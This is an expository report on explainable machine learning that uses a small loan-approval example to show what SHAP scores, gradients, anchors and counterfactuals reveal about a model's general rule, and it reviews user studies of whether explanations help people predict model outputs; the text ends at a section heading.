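# Explaining single decisions and understanding whole classes of machine learning systems

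## What is there to know about a machine learning system?

Machine learning produces a decision rule from examples, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. Lenders use such rules to score loan applicants, clinics use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and physicists use them to track particles. The rules are often accurate, but they are also often so large that the people who built them cannot describe in general terms how they work. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that developed in response to this difficulty. Many XAI methods explain one output at a time. For a refused loan, they score how much each fact about the applicant counted towards the refusal. A bank could store a million such explanations without anyone there understanding how the system decides in general.

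### From data to a rule

Suppose a lender checks three yes-or-no criteria: steady income, low debt and long credit history. The answers divide applicants into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. An approval rule either approves or rejects each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, including one that approves everybody and one that approves nobody. One of these, Rule A, approves anyone who meets at least two of the criteria.

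| Steady income | Low debt | Long credit history | Rule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

Suppose the lender got Rule A from files on past loans, each recording the three answers and whether the borrower repaid. The files cover only six of the eight kinds, with no borrowers who met no criteria and none who had only a long credit history. Most borrowers who met two or more criteria repaid, but most of those with only a steady income or only low debt did not. A rule that fits the files as well as possible must therefore approve the top four rows of the table and refuse the next two. It can approve or refuse either of the last two, which leaves four of the 256 possible rules that fit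 equally well.

More files of the same sort would not break the tie, but the choice of function class can. A function class is the set of rules from which the result could come. If the developer lets the computer search only among rules of the form "approve whoever meets at least *k* criteria", with *k* from 0 to 4, there are five candidates, and only Rule A fits. If the developer allows all 256 rules, something else has to decide between the four that fit, and the lender may end up approving people who have a long credit history, no steady income and heavy debts. An outsider also faces a function class, which is the set of rules she must regard as possible. If she knows nothing about the lender, it contains all 256.

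The learning procedure consists of the architecture (the general form of the rule, which fixes the function class), the data and the training method. It produces the trained model, a fixed rule that turns an input into an output. In a technical report on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC (2020) draw much the same distinction between the algorithm and the model it creates from training data.

Real systems go through the same steps, but they are too large for us to list every kind of applicant or every possible rule. Thirty yes-or-no criteria would give about a billion kinds of applicant, and the number of possible rules would have over 300 million digits. A neural network, the most common architecture for hard problems, is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes gradually to reduce the errors on the data. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*,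 Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) work through a small example with the grades of Portuguese school students. A simple linear model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and adds 0.77 for each point above that average. Both numbers are easy to interpret. A three-layer neural network that uses all the available facts about each student cuts the mean squared error on new data from 16.0 to 8.9, but a large value for one of its weights may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

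### Four objects of knowledge

A person can know about one decision of the lender's system, the trained model, the family of systems the model belongs to, or the part of the world that the files describe. People easily confuse these, but the lending case is small enough that we can tell them apart.

**One decision.** Dana has a steady income, high debt and a short credit history, and Rule A refuses her. A local explanation is an account of one output for one input. Hers might be that her debt is too high and her credit history too short, and that fixing either would have been enough. A feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each criterion's share in the output as a number. Unlike somebody with only the refusal letter, Dana now knows to correct the lender's record of her debt if it is wrong, or to pay some of the debt off and apply again. She has learned much less about how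 the rule treats her neighbour, who has low debt but neither a steady income nor a long credit history.

Explaining one decision can take only a small part of a rule. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin imagines a lender that refuses a loan if any one of several clauses is true, such as a short credit history together with at least one bad past trade. The rule could have hundreds of clauses, but the lender would need to show a refused client only one. Rule A can also take this form. It refuses anyone with unsteady income and high debt, unsteady income and a short history, or high debt and a short history. Dana's refusal falls under the last clause, which explains it completely and correctly without mention of the other two.

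**One trained model.** A global explanation describes how one trained model behaves over all its inputs. A draft of ISO/IEC's 2025 specification on explainability gives the example of a list of the rules or features that determine the model's outputs. Somebody who knows Rule A can fill in the whole table before anyone applies. She can also check things that no single decision shows, for instance that no criterion is enough on its own. Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, calls this gain intellectual control, meaning that a person can predict what the system will do with inputs she has only imagined. He adds that a simpler stand-in for the model can serve the same purpose if it represents the original faithfully. She still can't tell from a global explanation what rule the lender will use next year, after retraining the model on new files.

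**A family of systems.** A family is a set of trained models that share stated properties, such as architecture, training data or learning procedure. For example, a dozen lenders might each train a model on their own files, all using the "at least *k* criteria" function class. Someone who knows only this can tell that no model in the family will refuse an applicant for meeting one more criterion, and that none gives income more weight than debt. Both conclusions also apply to any model later trained with that function class. But she cannot tell whether a given lender would refuse Dana without knowing that lender's *k*.

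Statements of this kind exist for some real families. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of linear models, for which we can prove that training will reach a unique solution even on unseen data. He found no such guarantee for the deep learning methods of the time. Such a proof gives us knowledge of the learning procedure, but not of what a particular linear model has learned about, say, debt.

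**The world.** A person can know Rule A perfectly without knowing whether a long credit history makes people more likely to repay, because that is a question about borrowers. Freiesleben and colleagues call the study of a model for its own sake *model audit* and the use of a model to learn about a real process *scientific inference*, and they complain that current methods conflate the two. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and co-workers that shows the harm this can do. A model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This was correct about the data, since asthmatics did die less often, but they did so because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have taken away the treatment that kept asthmatics' death rate low.

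Somebody who understands the process behind the data can foresee this sort of failure and can say what will happen when circumstances or policies change. In credit scoring, for example, Lipton notes that a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, which does nothing for her ability to repay. Knowing the scoring model is enough to see that this raises her score, but it takes knowledge of borrowers to see that it also makes the score a worse guide to whether she will repay.

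Anyone who knows all of Rule A can easily work out any single decision, at least for a rule this small. Every other step between these objects needs extra information or assumptions, including the step people are most tempted to take, from single decisions back to the rule.

### Producing explanations and grasping the logic

*Technical explainability* is the ability to explain a system's outputs using a computational method. A system, or a family of systems, has *epistemic transparency* for a given person or community if they can grasp the general logic by which it decides. The absence of epistemic transparency is opacity, a word that philosophers define in several ways.

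A system can have either without the other. If the lender buys a large neural network with software that prints three scores beside every refusal, the system has technical explainability but may still be opaque to everyone who works there. A loan officer with Rule A on an index card has no explanation software and doesn't need any.

Epistemic transparency is always relative to a person. Access to the model does not guarantee it. Héder points out that anyone with the file can examine a trained model down to the last bit, yet people still call it a black box. They lack understanding, which depends on what they already know. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, observes that nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist, and that even fairly simple models are opaque to users without the right background.

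Philosophers disagree about what is lost when a model grows large. Páez thinks it is explanation, because a scientific explanation has to be true and people usually lack the access they would need to give a true account of a particular decision by a deep neural network. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think that neural networks are already explainable. They argue that a deduction from a thousand premises is still a deduction, and that complexity makes it harder to understand. They seem right that length alone does not disqualify an explanation, though one with a thousand premises is little help to the person who has it. Both sides accept that a person can have an explanation and fail to understand, which is enough to distinguish the two terms.

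The literature uses these terms differently from this report, and usage varies from one author to the next. The clearest conflict is between two official documents that nearly swap the meanings of explainability and interpretability. The 2020 ISO/IEC report defines explainability as the level of understanding of how a system came up with a given result, and interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework that the US standards agency published in 2023, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output.

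"Transparency" also has more than one meaning. Lipton uses it to mean some understanding of how a model works. NIST uses it to mean the extent to which information about a system is available to the people who deal with it. A lender that published its model's ten million weights on its website would make the system much more transparent in NIST's sense but no more transparent in Lipton's.

The terms are still used inconsistently. ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term for a property that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. This definition covers both the production of explanations and the audience's understanding, which the pair of terms above is meant to keep separate. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten of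 fifteen people from industry and academia took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, regardless of the output. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors hold that an interpretable model is thereby explainable, others hold the reverse, and others use the words interchangeably.

### Who needs to know what

Sometimes nobody needs to know any of this. People can measure a model's reliability, meaning how often its outputs are right over a stated population of cases, by counting. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that run without explanations, either because mistakes do little harm or because long study and use have earned them trust. In their view, people need explanations when they cannot write everything they care about into the goal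 that the computer optimises. For example, a lender may want a "fair" model but be unable to state fairness as a formula, so it has to judge fairness by looking at what the model does.

People should look at different things depending on how they are involved with the system. A rejected applicant like Dana wants to know why the lender refused her and what she could change, and a good local explanation can answer both questions, regardless of what the law entitles her to. Zhong notes that such applicants also ask whether the decision was fair. That question is harder to answer because fairness depends on how the lender treats other people, which an explanation of her own decision does not cover.

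An **engineer** has to find faults before they affect an applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so explanations of the cases already tested leave her guessing about the rest. She needs some understanding of the trained model's general logic to decide where to look next. If she retrains it every month, she also needs to know what stays the same across the resulting family of models.

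A **regulator** is responsible for all the applicants of many lenders. *Managing explanations* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) identifies the limited explainability of complex models as a problem for both financial institutions and regulators. Refusals that are each sensible could still come from a rule that treats some group badly, so Doshi-Velez and Kim classify detecting bias as a use of global knowledge.

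A **scientist** may want to know what makes people repay loans, without caring about the lender. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, she wants to know which features govern the formation of galaxies. A complete account of the model helps her only as far as the model is right about repayment or galaxies.

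## What does the explanation of one decision reveal about the general rule?

How much a reader can infer about other applicants from the explanation of one decision depends on the method that produced the explanation and on what she already knew about the model.

Four methods recur in the literature. SHAP, one of the most widely used, is a feature attribution method that divides the output among the features. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes very slightly. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input with a different output, such as the same applicant with $14,000 in the bank instead of $4,000. An anchor is a set of conditions, met by the input, under which the model gives the same output in a stated share of cases.

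### How SHAP divides up an output

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a sum among the players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the sum is the model's output for one input minus its average output over a reference population. This average is the baseline, the output we would expect if we knew nothing about the applicant. The features' scores must add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and the baseline.

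To find the shares, imagine learning the applicant's features one at a time. At each step, work out the average output over everybody who matches what you know so far, and credit the feature you have just learned with the change in that average. The credit depends on the order, so the SHAP score is the average over all possible orders. Write *n* for the number of features and *v*(*S*) for the average output when only the features in the set *S* are known. Then the score of feature *i* is

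φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and the fraction of factorials weights each set by the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Amir meets all three of the lender's criteria. We count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and suppose that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Rule A, which approves anyone who meets at least two criteria, approves four of the eight, so the baseline is 1/2 and Amir's scores must add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Suppose we first learn that he has a steady income. Rule A approves three of the four kinds of applicant with a steady income, so the average rises to 3/4 and income gets 1/4. If we then learn that he has low debt, the average rises to 1, because Rule A approves everyone who has both, and debt also gets 1/4. His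 long credit history then adds nothing. Rule A treats the criteria alike, so in every order the first two get 1/4 and the last gets 0. Each criterion comes first, second and last equally often, so its score is the average, (1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 = 1/6.

Rule A refuses Dana because steady income is the only condition she meets. The same calculation for her gives +1/6 for income and −1/3 each for debt and credit history. Her scores add up to 0 − 1/2 = −1/2, as they should.

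SHAP is popular partly because of a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once we settle how to treat unknown features, only one set of additive scores meets three requirements. The scores must add up correctly, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others. The theorem is a good argument for dividing the sum this way rather than another, but it doesn't settle whether two very different models can have the same scores.

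### Two rules with the same scores

Rule B approves anyone who meets an odd number of criteria. No lender would choose such a rule, but a model could still learn it, because nobody chooses the rule that training produces.

| Criteria met | Kinds of applicant | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 1 | approve | approve |
| two | 3 | approve | refuse |
| one | 3 | refuse | approve |
| none | 1 | refuse | refuse |

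Rule B also approves four of the eight, so the baseline is again 1/2. Learning that Amir has a steady income doesn't change the average, since Rule B approves two of the four kinds of applicant who have one. Learning that he also has low debt doesn't change it either. Whichever criterion comes last raises the average from 1/2 to 1 and is credited with the full 1/2. Each criterion comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets an average credit of 1/6.

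Amir's explanation is therefore the same under both rules, although they disagree on six of the eight kinds of applicant. Without a steady income, he would still get the loan under Rule A but not under Rule B, and he cannot tell from his scores which rule applies.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, give a formula that explains why the two rules give Amir the same SHAP scores. We can split any model's output into its average, an effect of each feature by itself, and interactions, which are effects that belong to a combination of features. A feature's SHAP score is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. For Amir, Rule B has no single-feature effects, only a three-way interaction of 1/2, so each criterion scores a third of that, or 1/6. Under Rule A, each criterion has an effect of 1/4 by itself, but there is also a three-way interaction of −1/4, because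 a third criterion adds nothing once an applicant has two. Each criterion therefore scores 1/4 − 1/12, which is also 1/6. Enouen and Liu also prove that we can use SHAP to answer every question about which model in a class we have only if the class has no interactions.

Effects can also cancel out. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives small examples in which exactly calculated SHAP scores mislead about which features matter. For a separate example, suppose a model uses two criteria and outputs 1 for applicants who meet both, 0 for those who meet one and 3 for those who meet neither. If the four combinations are equally common, the average output is 1. An applicant's SHAP scores add up to the difference between her output and this average, which is zero if she meets both criteria. Because the two criteria have the same effect on the output, each score is zero,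 even though losing either criterion would change her output from 1 to 0.

How many other rules would give Amir three scores of 1/6? The lender could treat each of the other seven kinds of applicant either way, so 2⁷ = 128 rules approve him. His scores add up to 1/2, so the baseline must be 1/2, and the rule must approve exactly three kinds of applicant besides his. The scores are also equal. If *f* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the SHAP formula gives the gap between the scores for income and debt as

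φ(income) − φ(debt) = 1/8 × [ *f*(income only) − *f*(low debt only) ] + 3/8 × [ *f*(income and history) − *f*(low debt and history) ]

Each bracket is −1, 0 or 1, so the gap can be zero only if both brackets are zero. The same holds for the other two pairs of criteria. The rule must therefore treat the three kinds of applicant who meet exactly one criterion alike, and likewise the three kinds who meet exactly two. The only way to get three more approvals is to approve exactly one of these groups. Approving those who meet two criteria gives Rule A, and approving those who meet one gives Rule B.

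Suppose Amir also knows that the lender's rule is monotone, meaning that meeting one more criterion never turns an approval into a refusal. Rule B is not monotone, since it approves a person with only a steady income but refuses the same person if she also has low debt. That leaves Rule A, so Amir can fill in the whole table from the explanation of one decision and his knowledge that the rule is monotone. Without the scores, monotonicity would have left 19 of the 128 rules.

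The scores narrow down the rule unusually well here because the example is so small. Amir's scores cut the 128 rules down to two, even without assuming monotonicity. Of the 128 rules that refuse Dana, only Rule A gives her scores of +1/6, −1/3 and −1/3, so she could work out the lender's entire rule from her refusal letter if it gave the scores as exact fractions. But with thirty yes-or-no criteria, scores rounded to three decimals can form only about 10⁹⁹ different explanations, so the number of rules that fit the average explanation still has over 300 million digits.

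### Different scores for the same decision

Two rules can share an explanation, and different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such conflicts occur by applying six attribution methods to models for four datasets. For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Methods did agree in some settings, such as on photographs, where SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) reached a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same image patches as features.

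Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such conflicts. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it. On the loan and reoffending data, the methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about a simple logistic regression, which suggests that the problem grows with model complexity.

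A conflict between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods often compute different quantities, in which case agreement would be surprising. Before calling a conflict a real disagreement, it recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and treat unknown features the same way, and then checking how large the approximation errors are.

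Changing only the baseline can make a relevant feature less relevant or even irrelevant, according to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024). Suppose we compare Amir with Dana instead of with the average applicant. The difference to share out is now 1 − 0 = 1. Both have a steady income, so income's score falls from 1/6 to 0. Low debt and a long credit history get 1/2 each, since Dana would have needed only one of them. Both scores for income are correct, but 1/6 is its share of the difference between Amir and the average applicant, and 0 is its share of the difference between Amir and Dana, so neither is "the importance of income" in Rule A.

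When features are correlated, we also have to choose how to average over an unknown one. If we don't know an applicant's credit history, we can draw histories from the whole population or only from people who resemble the applicant in the features we already know. The two methods agree in the lending example because all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. In real data they can differ a lot, and drawing from the whole population also uses the model's outputs for combinations of features that no real person has.

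### No better than random guessing

Rules A and B were chosen to cause a problem, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; last revised 2024) shows that the problem affects a whole class of methods.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near the input barely restricts its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

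Suppose someone wants to use the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would help this applicant. Any procedure for turning scores into an answer has two success rates, one for models where the true answer is yes and one for models where it is no. Someone who ignores the scores and randomly says yes 70% of the time will be right for 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second. These rates add up to 100%, as they would for any other percentage, so a procedure beats guessing only if its rates add up to more than 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no procedure based on complete and linear scores can guarantee this across a rich class of models.

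The proof uses the requirement that the scores add up. Because of the baseline, an applicant's scores depend partly on how the model treats people who are nothing like her. Suppose more income helps her in one model and hurts her in another. Both models can be changed far away from her, without changing their behaviour near her, until they give her the same scores. Any procedure that uses only the scores must then give the same answer for both models, so whatever it gains on one it loses on the other. Amir's question about losing his steady income is a small example of this, with Rules A and B as the two models.

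This result covers only the worst case. SHAP scores may well be better than guessing for the typical model that a bank would train, but a person who has only the scores cannot tell whether she is looking at a typical model.

If someone can run the model, it is simpler for her to try it on the inputs she is asking about. One query, for an applicant like Amir but without a steady income, is enough to tell Rule A from Rule B. For larger models, she can query a random sample of similar applicants to estimate the share the model approves. With about 9,600 queries, the estimate will be within one percentage point of the true share 95% of the time, however complicated the model is. Repeated queries work better than the scores because each one shows the model's behaviour only on the inputs in question. They will still miss rare exceptions, and they only work if she can say exactly what she wants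 to know. Dana cannot use them because she has only a letter from the bank.

Enouen and Liu object that these impossibility results test SHAP at a single input. They argue that if we knew how the scores change as each feature moves through its whole range, we could answer all the questions that Bilodeau and colleagues pose, and that the real weakness of SHAP is how it handles interactions between features. They seem right. But computing scores at many inputs requires running the model many times, so their defence applies to a collection of explanations made by somebody with access to the model, not to the one explanation an applicant gets.

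Enouen and Liu also suggest a practical check, which is to train an additive model on the same data. An additive model is a sum of one curve per feature, so it has no interactions. If it predicts as well as the complex model, SHAP scores are generally trustworthy for that dataset. On tabular data, additive models often match the best results, though some of them include interactions between pairs of features. In image recognition, additive models are much less accurate than complex ones, and Enouen and Liu found the same in bird classification.

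### What an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) asks more generally whether an explanation adds any information about the model's behaviour beyond what the prediction already reveals.

The recipient starts with a function class, the set of rules she regards as possible. Once she knows the model's output for one input, she can discard every rule that gives a different output there. When she also gets the explanation, she can discard every remaining rule that would have produced a different explanation. For Amir, 128 rules fit the prediction, and two of those also fit the explanation.

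An explanation can narrow the set of possible models without being informative about the general rule. A decision tree, for example, sorts an input by a series of questions such as "Is the income above $40,000?" and gives a fixed output at the end of each branch. The output changes only at the cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If we learn that the gradient is zero for one applicant, we can rule out trees with a cut-off at exactly that applicant's income, but we learn nothing about how the tree treats anyone else.

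Günther and colleagues therefore compare the functions that fit the prediction with those that also fit the explanation, based on the outputs each set allows for a random sample of other applicants. If both sets can produce the same patterns of outputs, the explanation adds no information about these applicants. An explanation is informative for a given sample size if there is some chance that it rules out at least one pattern for a sample of that size. A method is informative for a function class if, for every function in the class and practically every input, its explanations are informative once the samples are large enough. If its explanations are never informative at any sample size, the method is fully uninformative for that class.

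This standard is very easy to meet. Amir's scores meet it with a sample of one, because the person sampled might satisfy none of the criteria. His approval alone doesn't show whether the lender would approve her, but his scores imply that it would refuse her. Even so, all four methods fail to meet the standard on rich function classes.

| Method | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
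| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | linear functions; functions with limits on steepness and on how fast it changes; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one such tree per feature | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | decision trees of any depth, if the anchor has exceptions | decision trees of limited depth; trees of any depth, if the anchor has no exceptions |
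| Counterfactual | decision trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | decision trees of limited depth; functions with a known limit on steepness, if the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score; all the classes on the left, if it is the nearest possible counterfactual |

If a function is linear, its gradient and one output determine it completely. But suppose the function can also have wiggles too small to matter for any prediction. Even a very low wiggle can be very steep, so the gradient at one point could be anything and carries no information about the underlying line. The gradient becomes useful again if the recipient knows that it cannot change too quickly.

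The argument for SHAP instead uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. If the features are continuous, like an income measured without rounding, a random sample will contain nobody with exactly her income or debt. A deep enough tree can then assign any outputs to the people in the sample and use tiny regions elsewhere to produce the required scores for her. Limiting the depth prevents this, because a tree with at most *K* questions on any branch has at most 2^*K* different outputs.

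In the lending example, by contrast, everyone except the applicant who meets no criteria shares at least one answer with Amir. Real application forms fall between the two cases, with ages in whole years and many boxes to tick, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. This is only limited reassurance, because although SHAP counts as informative for any number of yes-or-no criteria, the argument needs a sample that contains every kind of applicant. For thirty criteria, that means at least a billion people.

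The result on sums of trees is also consistent with Enouen and Liu. The two seem to conflict because a sum with one tree per feature has no interactions and should be the ideal case for SHAP, but they again differ in how many inputs are explained. For such a model, the SHAP score for income is the height of the income curve at this applicant's income, minus the curve's average height. Scores for many incomes therefore trace the curve, but a single score gives only one point on it, and if the curve can jump arbitrarily, its height right next to that point could be anything.

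Anchors and counterfactuals can reveal something about the general rule, even without any limit on the function class, if they describe a whole region. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the same output for everyone who meets its conditions. If a counterfactual is the nearest one, everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as she did. An ordinary counterfactual gives only the output at one other point. Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

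A bank that stores a million explanations learns a million outputs, but if the method is fully uninformative for one of these function classes, the explanations add nothing that the bank can be certain of. One of their theorems shows that such a method stays fully uninformative for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as they do not overlap). Each explanation constrains the function only on a part of the space that can be as small as we like, and a rich class has functions that satisfy all the constraints and still behave arbitrarily on the sample.

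The framework counts only functions that an explanation rules out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave what many explanations make probable to future work. An analyst who sees income matter in the same way in a million cases has some reason to expect it in the next one, as she would with any repeated observation. But that reason comes from the regularity of the sample, and she would need to be sure that the next applicant comes from the same population.

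### Adding what the recipient needs to know

The negative results still matter for real models, even though every real tree has finite depth and every real network has a finite number of weights, because a limit helps only a recipient who knows about it. If a bank uses a tree with three questions per branch but doesn't tell Dana, she is in the same position as if the tree had three thousand per branch.

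An explanation is also uninformative to someone who already knows the rule. Someone who knows that the model is linear with a slope of one in every feature learns nothing from the gradient, and an officer who has Rule A written on an index card learns nothing about it from Dana's scores. An explanation helps a person generalise when they know enough to interpret it but do not yet know the rule.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider attach facts about how the model behaves near the case, which does not require describing the whole function class. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will reach that balance at 34, when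 her income will probably have changed too. The counterfactual is true of a 32-year-old with $14,000, but it does not guarantee that the model will approve her two years later, or that $15,000 would be as good as $14,000.

A bank with access to its own model can check this and tell her. According to the example card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, a refused applicant should put at least 100 Deutschmarks into a savings account. This advice holds as long as he does not open a checking account, but changes in his job or the number of his dependants could alter the decision. The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region in which it stays valid, and uninformative without any such region around either the applicant or the counterfactual.

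SHAP scores need more supporting information before a reader can generalise from them. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP score for age rises with age among patients similar to the one being explained. Yet the model would predict a lower risk for this patient if he were older, because changing his age also changes the scores of his other features, such as whether exercise gives him chest pain. A doctor who looked only at the age scores could easily conclude the opposite. If the model were additive, each score would depend only on its own feature, and rising scores would mean rising predictions. Few useful models are additive everywhere, but many may be nearly additive among similar patients. The proposed card therefore shows how far the prediction can move when age changes within that neighbourhood. If the range is too wide, the doctor knows not to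 infer from rising age scores that the predicted risk would rise too.

All of this extra information comes from examining the model beyond the one decision. It is a small piece of global explanation, delivered together with the local one. In general, an explanation of one decision supports conclusions about other decisions only if the recipient already knows the function class or gets equivalent information about the region around her case. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats explanations as statistics of complicated functions, to be handled with the same care as any other statistic. We can infer quite a lot about a town from an average income of $50,000 if we already know how incomes there are spread around the average. Otherwise, everybody might earn $50,000, or a single millionaire might live among people who earn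 almost nothing.

### Debugging and exploration

Many people who use these methods would reply that they never meant to prove anything. An engineer can look at a few dozen explanations for ideas about what might be wrong with a model, even if the tool is sometimes misleading. Günther and colleagues agree that explanations can be a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional unjustified conclusion may do little damage. They direct their criticism at high-risk uses in which people rely on the explanation.

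An engineer can test ideas about the whole model that she gets from the explanation of one decision. Suppose SHAP gives a large score to a refused applicant's application number. In the version of SHAP that draws the values of unknown features from the whole population, a feature that the model never uses always gets exactly zero, so a nonzero score that is not just an approximation error proves that the number affects some outputs. This conclusion applies to the trained model as a whole and requires no knowledge of the function class, but it is weak because the number might matter for one applicant in a billion or for all of them. To estimate how often it matters, the engineer can change the application numbers of a few thousand applicants, run the model again and count how many decisions change.

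## What do people conclude from explanations of single decisions?

People who see explanations usually feel they understand a model better, but they often do little better when tested. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations had positive effects on how well people felt they understood a model but mixed effects on how well they understood it when tested.

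A common test measures simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well a person can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Someone who had worked out Rule A from Dana's scores would predict every output in the test correctly.

### Predicting the next output

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of scores. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than was justified by the increase in their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain came from questions altered in set ways, such as by changing the context, on which accuracy rose from 76% to 82%.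 Accuracy stayed at about 53% on follow-up questions written by language models. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a gain of several points. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so newer models may explain themselves better.

Researchers now often avoid the cost of such experiments by having a second language model play the reader. This is a poor way to find out what people conclude. In the same study, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these stand-ins can make predictions without using the explanation. It also cites a 2024 finding that language models' explanations are not consistent when the input changes. A reader can therefore apply an explanation sensibly to a similar question and still predict the model's answer incorrectly.

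In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 crowd workers each spent about 90 minutes with a model that sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake. During training, participants guessed the output for a review, saw the words that most influenced the model's output, and then edited the review while watching the output change. Each participant saw outputs for about 225 different texts on average. They were given a test review without an explanation after every two training reviews. For BERT, a neural network for text, participants guessed the output correctly 57.1% of the time after training without explanations, 56.4% after training with LIME and 56.6% after training with Integrated Gradients. No explanation in the study improved these guesses significantly, even for a simple linear model, where the highlighting showed the model's actual weights.

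In the editing task, participants tried to change BERT's output on test reviews. Those who had trained without explanations succeeded 12.4% of the time, and those who had trained with LIME succeeded 7.7% of the time. Another group had also seen a list of the 20 words most typical of each class, taken from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. They succeeded 31.6% of the time, although they were no better than the others at guessing outputs. People seem able to learn a few words that push the model's output toward one class or the other without learning how it classifies a whole review. Arora and colleagues also describe an experiment on property prices in which participants could predict the outputs of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight.

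Results also depend on which cases people see. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that participants predicted outputs significantly better after seeing explanations of counterfactual cases and of cases the model got wrong, especially with LIME. Counterfactual cases help because they show where the output changes. However, participants found SHAP explanations harder to understand for cases near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can flip the output.

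### The illusion of explanatory depth

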